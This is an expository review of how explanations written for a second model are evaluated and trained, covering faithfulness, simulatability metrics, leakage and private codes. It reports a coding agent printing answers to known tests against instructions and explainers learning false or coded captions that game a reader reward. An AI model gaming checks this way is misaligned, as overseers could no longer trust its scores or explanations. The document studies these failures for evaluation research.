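# Faithfulness and auditability of explanations written for a model to read

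## What changes when a model reads the explanation

Explanations of AI models, captions of images and summaries of evidence have traditionally been written for people. A growing number of systems now give such texts to a second model, which must use the text alone to answer a question, predict an output or reconstruct something. The second model's success is used to grade the text and, in some systems, to train the model that writes it. This method costs little and can grade more texts than any panel of human readers could. But it doesn't establish whether the text is faithful to what it describes, or whether a person could check.

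In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to produce explanations for a language model, rather than a person, to read. They have a coding agent rewrite small statistical models and the text each one prints to describe itself. They score this text by whether a language model can answer numerical questions from it. For example, given the printed equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, the language model should predict 5.97 when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. This scoring requires no experiments on people.

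### Source, explainer and reader

The source is what the text is about. The explainer is the model that writes the text, and the reader is the model that has to use it. Three cases show how different the sources can be.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) study explanations of text classifiers, such as one that assigns a short biography to an occupation. Here the source is the classifier's behaviour, and the reader is a language model. The reader sees a description of the task and, depending on the test, examples of the classifier's outputs with explanations of them. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new biographies, including its mistakes. Researchers call such a reader a simulator, and define simulatability as how well it predicts the classifier when it has the explanations.

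*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that can see images to write captions for a small language model that cannot. The small model gets the caption and multiple-choice questions about the image. If the caption contains the words "red frisbee", the small model can pick red for a question about the frisbee's colour.

The source can also be an activation, the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer and one position in a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training an explainer to turn this vector into English and a reader to turn the English back into a vector. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the better the score. A person can't tell what a vector means by looking at it, as they could with a photograph, which limits how well they can check the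 explanation.

### Truth, faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness, auditability

Truth belongs to single claims. "The frisbee is red" is correct or incorrect about a photograph, whatever anyone does with the sentence.

A faithful explanation of a model must do more than state correct facts about inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the accompanying explanation cites her low income. If her income is low, the explanation is plausible and states a true fact about her, but it is unfaithful because income did not drive the decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's own example, a judge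 reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reason. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses something, so probably no method will be strictly faithful.

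Plausibility depends on the audience. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to the audience, whether or not it is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that an explanation's usefulness, meaning how much it improves the reader's answers, is not evidence of whether it is faithful. They had human users in mind, but their argument doesn't depend on the user being human. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the reasons for a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, although none of the highlights are related to what the model computed.

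Auditability is whether a person can check the text's claims against the source with reasonable effort. A person can check the colour of a frisbee by looking at the photograph, but checking a description of an activation can take far more work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a description that lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the activation as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The model that reads the description may need only the list of words to rebuild the activation vector. The claim about a decision could then be false and affect the reconstruction score only to the extent that its wording changed the rebuilt vector. To test the claim, a researcher has to alter the activation and see whether the original model's output changes as the description implies.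 This takes specialist work, and Šekrst and Geld doubt that it scales.

### One picture, four captions

An invented example shows how an explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. In a photograph, a girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree with a red kite in its branches. The question is "What colour is the kite?", and the options are (A) blue, (B) red, (C) yellow and (D) white. The model that reads the explanation has adapted to this explainer over a long training run.

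| Caption | True of the photograph? | Plausible to someone without the photograph? | Reader's chance of answering correctly | What a person needs for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree." | Yes | Yes | 1 in 4, a guess | One look |
| "The answer is B." | Describes nothing in it | Nothing to judge | Near certain | The list of questions |
| "A dog sleeps under the tree." | No | Yes | Near certain | One look |
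| "A red kite hangs in a bare tree." | Yes | Yes | Near certain | One look |

The caption about the girl is true and easy to check, but useless for this question. "The answer is B" is leakage, because it gives the reader the answer instead of evidence for it. An explainer can only leak an answer if it sees the question or can guess it, which does happen. Singh and colleagues ran their coding agent against 43 tests and held back another 157. Some of the rewritten models scored high on the 43 and much lower on the 157. Inspection showed that these models often printed the answers to the known tests, although the instructions had told the agent not to do this.

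The photograph contains no sleeping dog, but the reader still answers "red" because this explainer's captions in training mentioned a sleeping dog mostly when red was the right answer. Such wording is a private code, meaning a false statement from which one particular reader has learned to extract correct information. A different model given the same caption would guess. The fourth caption is the kind everybody wants, but nobody could tell it from the two above it by the reader's answers alone. The table has no column for faithfulness because a photograph has no reasoning process to be faithful to. If the source were a classifier or an activation, the table would need that column, and the check would take more than one look.

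### What human readers checked for free

Human readers used to test explanations just by reading them, though nobody had designed this test. People read words in their ordinary sense, so they understand "red" only from words that mean or imply it. They have not trained alongside the explainer, so a private code would not work on them. They also notice absurd claims. Someone looking at a photograph will object, unprompted, if the explanation describes a sleeping dog that isn't there. This check takes no extra work, because they were reading the explanation anyway.

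A model in the same position may provide neither safeguard. A multiple-choice reader can choose an option for every caption, even a nonsensical one, and the score measures only whether that option was right.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and that human ratings of quality measure plausibility instead. Human readers did ensure that words kept their usual meanings, and they complained about gross errors about visible things. There were also good reasons to replace human readers with models. Poché and colleagues point out that studies with people are expensive and hard to scale. Xing and colleagues trained on about 75,000 images, with a group of candidate captions for each image and repeated questions for each caption, which is more than any team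 of annotators could keep up with. But Singh and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well their score, which comes from a language model, reflects readability for people.

### The reader's success as a reward

Let x be the source, z the text that the explainer writes about it, q a question and a* the correct answer. The reader reward is the probability that the reader answers correctly given the text and the question:

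$$R(z) = p_{\text{reader}}(a^{*} \mid z, q)$$

With several questions about one source, the reward is the average over them. The source x does not appear on the right-hand side and affects the reward only through a*, and no term compares the claims in z with x. In the invented example, R is about 0.25 for the caption about the girl in the green coat and close to 1 for each of the other three captions.

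The formula takes a different form in each of the three cases. For the simulator, a* is the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct, and Poché and colleagues use the result to evaluate explanations but don't train an explainer on it. Xing and colleagues estimate the probability as the share of sampled questions that the reader answers correctly. An activation has no list of possible answers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the probability with the negative squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. They state that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable by people, or even related in meaning to the activation.

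Reinforcement learning uses the reader's results to train the explainer. The explainer writes several candidate texts for the same source, each text gets a reward based on the reader's result, and an update to the explainer's parameters makes texts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. The reward is a single number per text that doesn't show why the text did well, so training can reinforce a code that happens to work as much as a true, helpful detail. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training for language models, distinguishes the resulting failure, over-optimisation, from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. In over-optimisation, the model does improve at what the score measures, but the score only approximates the goal.

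The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With π for the explainer in training, π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model and λ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[R(z)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\big]$$

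If the explainer now gives a caption a probability of 0.1 and the starting model gave it 0.001, the logarithms differ by about 4.6. With λ at 0.05, that caption adds 0.23 to the penalty. The penalty therefore falls on wording to which the starting model gave a low probability. It discourages false captions only indirectly, to the extent that the starting model was accurate about the source and gave such captions a low probability.

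### Fixed readers and readers trained with the explainer

The reader's parameters can stay fixed while the explainer adapts to it, or the two models can be trained together and adapt to each other. Xing and colleagues use an existing language model as the reader that scores their captions, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the explainer and reader together.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured how training an explainer and a reader together affects the text. The explainer sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and the reader has to pick the scene described. After training, the researchers replaced the reader with people. One explainer had started with no English, only 100 arbitrary symbols. On difficult pairs, its jointly trained reader chose correctly 98% of the time, while people were right 50% of the time,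 which is chance.

Starting from an English captioning model only partly helped. Without a KL penalty, the trained reader reached 82% and people reached 62%, and the messages degraded into strings like "it is camping camping". With the penalty, the trained reader reached 79% and people reached 69%. The sentences became readable but were not always true. For example, one message placed a character on top of a tent when he was not there. Another explainer, trained by a different method, used "tree" to mean the ground.

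A further experiment ruled out false and ungrammatical messages by limiting the explainer to captions that people had written for the target scene. As the researchers let more parts of the two models adapt, the trained reader's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. In one round the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained reader picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two models had settled on some additional meaning, perhaps a yellow hat or darker pixels. This is harder to detect than the invented dog, because a person checking each claim in the caption would find nothing wrong. The models were small by present standards and the scenes were synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism requires only two models that learn together.

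Keeping the reader fixed removes that mechanism. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a reader on human captions chosen to tell the scenes apart, froze it, and found that its success predicted people's success. When they used it to train explainers, one scored 88% with the fixed reader and 87% with people. Another scored 80% and 68%, so a gap can remain. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) explains both results. A fixed reader keeps the explainer's wording close to the language the reader originally learned from, but the explainer can still exploit statistical oddities in the reader's behaviour. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) identifies one such oddity, overconfidence. Explainers trained against an overconfident reader picked up conventions that failed with other readers. Training against an ensemble of readers prevented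 this drift, and the explainers could communicate with readers they had not trained with.

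## Testing an explanation by what a model can predict from it

To grade explanations or train an explainer by a reader's success, we first have to measure that success. When the source is a model, the usual measure is simulatability, and the test for it has five steps.

1. Choose the model to be explained and record its outputs on a set of inputs, including its mistakes.
2. Obtain explanations, either of single outputs or of the model as a whole.
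3. Show the explanations to a simulator, usually with some of the inputs and outputs they belong to.
4. Ask the simulator to predict the explained model's outputs on new inputs, and score the predictions.
5. Ask the same simulator for the same predictions without the explanations, and subtract this baseline from the score.

The baseline matters because a capable simulator can predict a great deal unaided. It knows that banks refuse applicants with heavy debts, so it will guess many of a lending model's decisions without reading any explanation. With A for the share of correct predictions, the simulatability gain is the difference between the two conditions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement, and call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

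$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no net difference, and negative if they mislead.

Suppose a bank tests explanations of its lending model on 200 new applications. Without explanations, the simulator predicts 140 decisions correctly, or 70%. With them it predicts 155, or 77.5%. The gain is 7.5 percentage points, and the NSG is 0.075/0.30, or 25%. Both are net figures, so the explanations may have corrected 25 predictions and spoiled 10. A stronger simulator might improve from 180 correct predictions to 186. Its gain is only 3 points, but its NSG is 0.03/0.10, or 30%. With the stronger simulator, the same explanations look worse by gain and better by NSG, so neither number means much unless the report also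 gives the simulator and its baseline accuracy.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output from an input and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, it sees an input with its output and explanation, and predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the input. Forward simulation is prone to leakage, since a simulator that reads "refused because her income is too low" can copy the output from the explanation. Leakage-adjusted scores are meant to correct for this afterwards. Most of the designs below prevent direct copying by testing the simulator only on inputs whose explanations it never sees.

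### From human to model simulators

Simulation was originally a task for people. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim gave forward simulation its standard definition in 2017, with a human making the predictions, and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested people on both forward and counterfactual simulation in 2020. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations highlighting important words gave those participants mixed to weak help.

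Even an explanation that helps people predict a model's behaviour may help only modestly. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) asked 50 people to predict whether a question-answering model had got a question right, a looser task than predicting the answer itself. The model was right on half of the 100 questions. People who saw the question and the model's answer judged correctly 58.2% of the time. When they also saw simpler sub-questions and the model's answers to those, they reached 63.5%. Adding the sub-questions without the model's answers to them gave no improvement (56.6%), so the useful information was in those answers.

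Such studies are slow. When Mills and colleagues later checked their automated test against people, ten labellers worked 40 hours each to complete 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes of work per prompt.

### Explanations for training examples only

In ALMANACS, OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than a person, predicts the model's answers. The benchmark consists of yes/no questions about invented scenarios, on 12 topics such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power-seeking. Mills and colleagues chose questions without an objectively correct answer, so that GPT-4 could not succeed just by working out the right one. They built the questions from templates, each with five blanks and 15 possible phrases per blank, and kept some phrases out of the training questions, so GPT-4 has to predict the model's behaviour in situations that differ from the examples it has seen.

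For each test question, GPT-4 receives the ten most similar training questions, each with an explanation and the explained model's probability of answering yes. It then predicts the model's probability of answering yes to the test question, without seeing an explanation for it. The score is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, where lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One was a contrasting question, meaning a similar question that the model had answered differently, and another was the model's own written reasoning. The other two listed the 25 most important words in the question, as ranked by the model's attention weights or by Integrated Gradients, a method that traces an output back to its inputs. None of the four reliably helped. Without explanations,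 GPT-4's average divergence was 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.08 for the larger. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the smaller model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the larger. Some individual effects were larger, in both directions. Contrasting questions cut the divergence from 0.19 to 0.15 on sycophancy for the smaller model, while written reasoning raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 on situational awareness for the larger.

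This null result could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 could not use explanations at all. To test this, Mills and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the language model with a simple formula of five weighted inputs, so that they knew the true explanation. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which blanks mattered, and 0.16 with the actual weights. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of a simple model.

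They argue that simulatability is necessary for an explanation to be both faithful and complete, because such an explanation would allow accurate predictions. That holds only if the simulator can use the explanation. A full copy of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, yet a person could predict almost nothing from it. A failed test therefore counts against the explanation and the simulator together, and a control like the one with the formula is needed to tell which is at fault. The scores are out of date, since both explained models were small even in 2023, but the design is still a useful template.

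### Predictions on altered inputs

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested a model's explanations against its later answers. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it then answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

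Their procedure starts with one question, the model's answer and its explanation. A language model writes related questions, and people judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each. Let C* be the set of related questions for which it does, h(x′) the answer people infer for a question x′, and o(x′) the answer the model actually gives. Precision is the share of matches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^{*}|}\sum_{x' \in C^{*}} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

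If the explanation implies an answer to six of ten related questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of the six, precision is 83%. The other four questions don't count. An explanation could therefore score well by applying only to near-copies of the original question, so the design also measures generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*. Generality rises as the explanation covers more varied cases.

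Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that need several reasoning steps. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether a model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. GPT-4 once explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. To check the measure, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

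People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so noisy ratings can't be the only reason the first correlation is so low. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human approval is a poor guide to faithfulness.

Precision has two weaknesses. First, people use their own knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation, so a mismatch between their prediction and the model's answer may come from a belief that isn't in the explanation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that has the belief that omnivores can use chopsticks but not the belief that pigs are omnivores, so it could answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting itself. Second, Mayne and colleagues point out that precision has no baseline. A reader might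 have predicted many of the same answers without the explanation, and a precision of 80% doesn't show how many.

### Training the simulator or prompting it

In ALMANACS, GPT-4 learned about the explained model from ten examples in a prompt. Pruthi and colleagues (2021) instead trained a simulator on explanations. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) use a version of this approach in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They train two simulators with the same architecture as the explained model, one on inputs with explanations and one on inputs alone, and compare how well each reproduces the explained model's outputs. They used two small language models and two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence. Explanations that linked pairs of phrases helped the simulator more than explanations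 that highlighted single words or pairs of words, even when the number of words shown was the same. The simulator trained with explanations does see them for the test inputs, so they may contain only words from the input, because free text could give away the output.

Training the simulator can change which explanations look good. Mills and colleagues note that attention weights and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods in Pruthi and colleagues' tests, yet neither helped GPT-4 in ALMANACS. The comparison is not clean, because the tasks and models differed. But a likely reason is that a simulator trained on thousands of examples can learn what a list of highlighted words means, while a prompted simulator has to interpret the list with little preparation, as a person would. A trained simulator can therefore use more of the information in an explanation, including information that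 no person could extract, but it may also learn a private code.

ConSim, a 2025 framework by Poché and colleagues for concept-based explanations, prompts the simulator. Concept-based methods split a classifier's activations into components, describe each with a list of words, and report which components count towards which class. For a classifier of biographies, one component might have the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and count towards "dentist". The simulator gets the task description, the concepts for each class and, in some versions, example texts with the classifier's outputs and the concepts active in each. It then predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier got half of these texts wrong, so a simulator that always chose the correct label would match its outputs only 50% of the time.

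It may still be easier for a language model to classify a biography than to work out how a classifier treats it. ConSim therefore includes a version that replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations. Of the methods it compared, sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation ranked above the baseline without explanations, while principal component analysis and singular value decomposition came near the bottom. The ranking was consistent across datasets, classifiers and simulators. A 2026 replication found broadly the same ranking but raised doubts about what the scores measure. With the real class names visible, even the better methods were barely distinguishable from the baseline.

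### Can a model's own explanations help another model predict it?

Language models can also explain their own answers, and in 2026 several groups tested whether these explanations help predict a model's other answers. The most positive result comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took pairs of records from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair differed in at most two features, for example the patient's age. The simulator saw the first record and the model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted the model's answer to the second. Using existing records avoided the medically inconsistent patients that invented alterations had produced.

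Averaged over five simulators, every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

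A gain in prediction accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation contains information about the model that wrote it, since any sensible account of heart disease might help. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing the explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the explained model | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
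|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation improved predictions more than another family's explanation did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically reliable but small: another family's explanation gave between 88% and 95% of the same gain, so a different model could supply most of the useful content. The models that wrote these substitute explanations had not studied the explained model's other answers, and an outside observer that had might close the remaining gap.

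Part of the gain comes from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes that don't occur. When the explained model gave the same answer to both records, simulators without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Weaker simulators had more of this error to correct. Qwen3-32B gained 11.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.8. Normalising narrows the difference, giving NSGs of about 34% and 23% respectively.

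The subject matters at least as much. NSG averaged 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a different kind of task, in which simulators read a transcript of a model's behaviour, with or without the model's free-form explanation, and judged claims about what would change the behaviour. Ordinary self-explanations from Qwen3-8B gave no improvement across five simulators, although the same model had an NSG of 29% in Mayne and colleagues' tests. Those from a far larger Qwen model did no better. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results.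 If so, a good NSG on patient records is weak evidence that the same model's explanations can be trusted on other tasks.

NSG is also hard to compare before and after training if the training changes the model's behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that its behaviour and its stated rules agree. When the training adjusted the behaviour, a simulator that never saw the rules went from 73.0% to 78.5% correct, because the model had become more predictable in general. If accuracy with the rules were 82% both before and after training, NSG would still drop from 33% to 16%.

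A test can also inflate the gain from explanations by counting a refusal to guess as a wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) scored refusals this way. It used altered yes/no questions and two simulators, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. Self-explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 guessed on 57% of questions without an explanation and 91% with one, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. On the questions where it did guess, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%, so most of the overall gain came from guessing more often.

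### How far model simulators agree with people

Hong and Roth also gave the test to 28 people, who had to guess every time. Seeing the explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. The model simulators' scores rose far more, though the different treatment of refusals makes the gains hard to compare. The participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases a persuasive but irrelevant detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction. With or without explanations, the model simulator gave the same yes/no prediction as the people about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two random guessers.

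Earlier comparisons gave better results, but on a narrower task. Chen and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 what an explanation implied about a related question, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the multi-step questions, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.504 between people, compared with 0.339 between an older GPT-3 model and people. Agreement was low on a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, where kappa was 0.296 between GPT-4 and people and 0.265 between people.

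In the check on ALMANACS, neither people nor GPT-4 showed a clear overall benefit from any kind of explanation. They differed on individual topics, though. Written reasoning and highlighted words helped people predict hiring decisions, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic, so it needed explanations less. Mills and colleagues conclude that the benchmark should supplement human tests, not replace them.

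These results justify using a model simulator to screen many explanation methods with few resources. They also justify using it to judge what a text implies, provided its agreement with people is known for that kind of text. They don't justify assuming that a person would gain as much from an explanation as a model does. Agreement between a person and a model also doesn't show that either used the explanation, since both can ignore it and reach the same answer from shared general knowledge.

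The explainers in these comparisons had not been trained on the simulator's success. Such training can create a gap that agreement before training would not predict, as it did for one of the explainers that Lazaridou and colleagues trained against a fixed reader.

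## How a model can pass the prediction test without using the explanation

A simulator can do well on a prediction test without learning anything from the explanation about how the model works. It can do the model's task itself and give its own answer, which will often match the model's. Even a good explanation then improves its predictions only a little, because they are already accurate. The explanation can also contain the model's output in some form, so that the simulator only has to copy it. Its predictions then improve a lot, even if the explanation contains nothing else of use.

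### Doing the task instead of predicting the model

The 2026 replication of ConSim, by Poché and colleagues, covers six datasets: short biographies, news articles, two sets of film reviews and two sets of texts labelled by emotion. Besides concepts, it tests attributions and rationales. Attributions score the words of a text by how much they contributed to the classifier's output. Rationales justify an output in ordinary sentences. A small language model wrote the rationales, so they may contain little information about the classifier. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

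Each run used 40 texts, 20 for the simulator to learn from and 20 for it to predict. As in ConSim, the classifier had misclassified half of the texts. The first baseline, which was the shortest prompt, contained only a task description and the class names. A second baseline added the 20 learning texts with the classifier's outputs. The explanation prompts added concepts for each class, or an attribution or rationale for each learning text. Poché and colleagues compared each explanation prompt with the baseline that was identical except for the explanations, over 50 random draws of texts.

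For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three matches per hundred predictions. Attributions reliably helped only Qwen, and rationales reliably helped none of the three. Llama scored below its baseline with every explanation prompt, although the drop for concepts without examples was within the noise. This may be because Llama was the weakest of the four simulators.

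The baselines, on the other hand, were high. With only the task description and class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Let s be the score, r the share of matches on texts that the classifier got right, and w the share on texts that it got wrong. Since the two groups are equally large and r cannot exceed 1,

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 2s - r \;\geq\; 2(0.7) - 1 = 0.4$$

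In each batch of 20 texts, the classifier gets ten right and ten wrong. A score of 0.7 means that the simulator matched the classifier's output on 14 texts. At most ten of these can be texts that the classifier got right, so the simulator must have matched at least four of the classifier's errors.

The simulator had seen none of the classifier's outputs, so it must have made the same mistakes independently. This is plausible where classes are easy to confuse. For the biographies, Poché and colleagues chose groups of occupations that the classifier often mixed up, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, and a language model may well misread the same biographies in the same way. Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore prevents a simulator from passing the test by always finding the correct label, but not by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

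Other results also suggest that the simulators relied mostly on their own reading of the texts. Predictions under different prompts, including the one with only the class names, agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time. On the IMDB film reviews, where the correct label is easy to find, every simulator given only the class names matched the correct label more than 90% of the time. Under all prompts, the simulators matched the classifier 45% to 53% of the time, so they were labeling the reviews by their content instead of predicting the classifier's errors. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they would otherwise disagree, generally lowered the scores.

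The content of the explanations made surprisingly little difference to the score. In the group of dentist, physician and surgeon, a sparse autoencoder produced the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as support for "dentist". Singular value decomposition produced a concept about scholarship, professors and faculty, and listed it as counting against "dentist". The first is a better description of how to recognise a dentist, but both methods had an average score of 0.712 over the concept prompts.

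As in ALMANACS, the explanations could be uninformative, or the simulator could be failing to use them, here perhaps because classifying the text directly is easier. Similar results appeared with three types of explanation and three simulators, so a shared fault in the test is more likely than a separate fault in each method, but Poché and colleagues don't rule out separate faults. The gains were clearest on GoEmotions, a dataset with labels as close as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse unaided. This fits the idea that a simulator uses explanations more when it can't easily do the task without them.

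An explanation can also improve predictions by helping the simulator do the task itself. Mills and colleagues give the example of calculus questions. If the explained model usually answers correctly, a method that only writes calculus lessons will help a simulator predict its answers, although the lessons contain nothing about the model. Comparing against a baseline without explanations doesn't remove this gain, because the baseline simulator doesn't get the lessons.

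### Explanations that give the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate leakage from other ways an explanation can help. They used commonsense multiple-choice questions and a task called SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a simulator, the 220-million-parameter language model T5-Base, to predict the explained model's outputs. During training they sometimes hid the input and sometimes the explanation, so that the simulator learned to work with either alone.

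For each item i, with input xᵢ, explanation êᵢ and model output ŷᵢ, the simulator makes three predictions: from the input, from the explanation, and from both. An indicator such as 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ] is 1 if the prediction from what follows the bar is correct and 0 if it isn't. An item counts as leaking, written kᵢ = 1, when the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages the gain within the leaking and non-leaking groups, and then gives each group equal weight:

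$$k_i = \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid \hat e_i], \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

An invented case with 100 items shows the effect.

| Group | Items | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
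| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All items | 100 | 68 (68%) | 90 (90%) | +22 points |

The raw gain is 22 points, but LAS is (30 − 10)/2, or 10 points. The explanations made predictions worse on items where they did not reveal the output. The raw gain does not show this because leaking items outnumbered the others four to one.

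The same thing happened with real explanations. On the commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of a model's answers using explanations the model had written to fit those answers. Its accuracy with human-written explanations was only 90.1%, but the human explanations had a LAS of 14.7, compared with −1.3 for the model's. On SNLI, another model's explanations gave a simulator accuracy of 93.7% and a LAS of −15.8.

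Leakage in this sense is not always a fault. One SNLI item pairs a premise about a girl with the sentence "A boy runs into a wall", and a model explained its answer with "A girl is not a boy." The simulator could infer "contradiction" from those words alone, but they are also the relevant evidence. The leakage indicator cannot distinguish an explanation like this from one that only restates the answer. Measured with the simulator, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on SNLI, so Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as proof that an explanation is bad.

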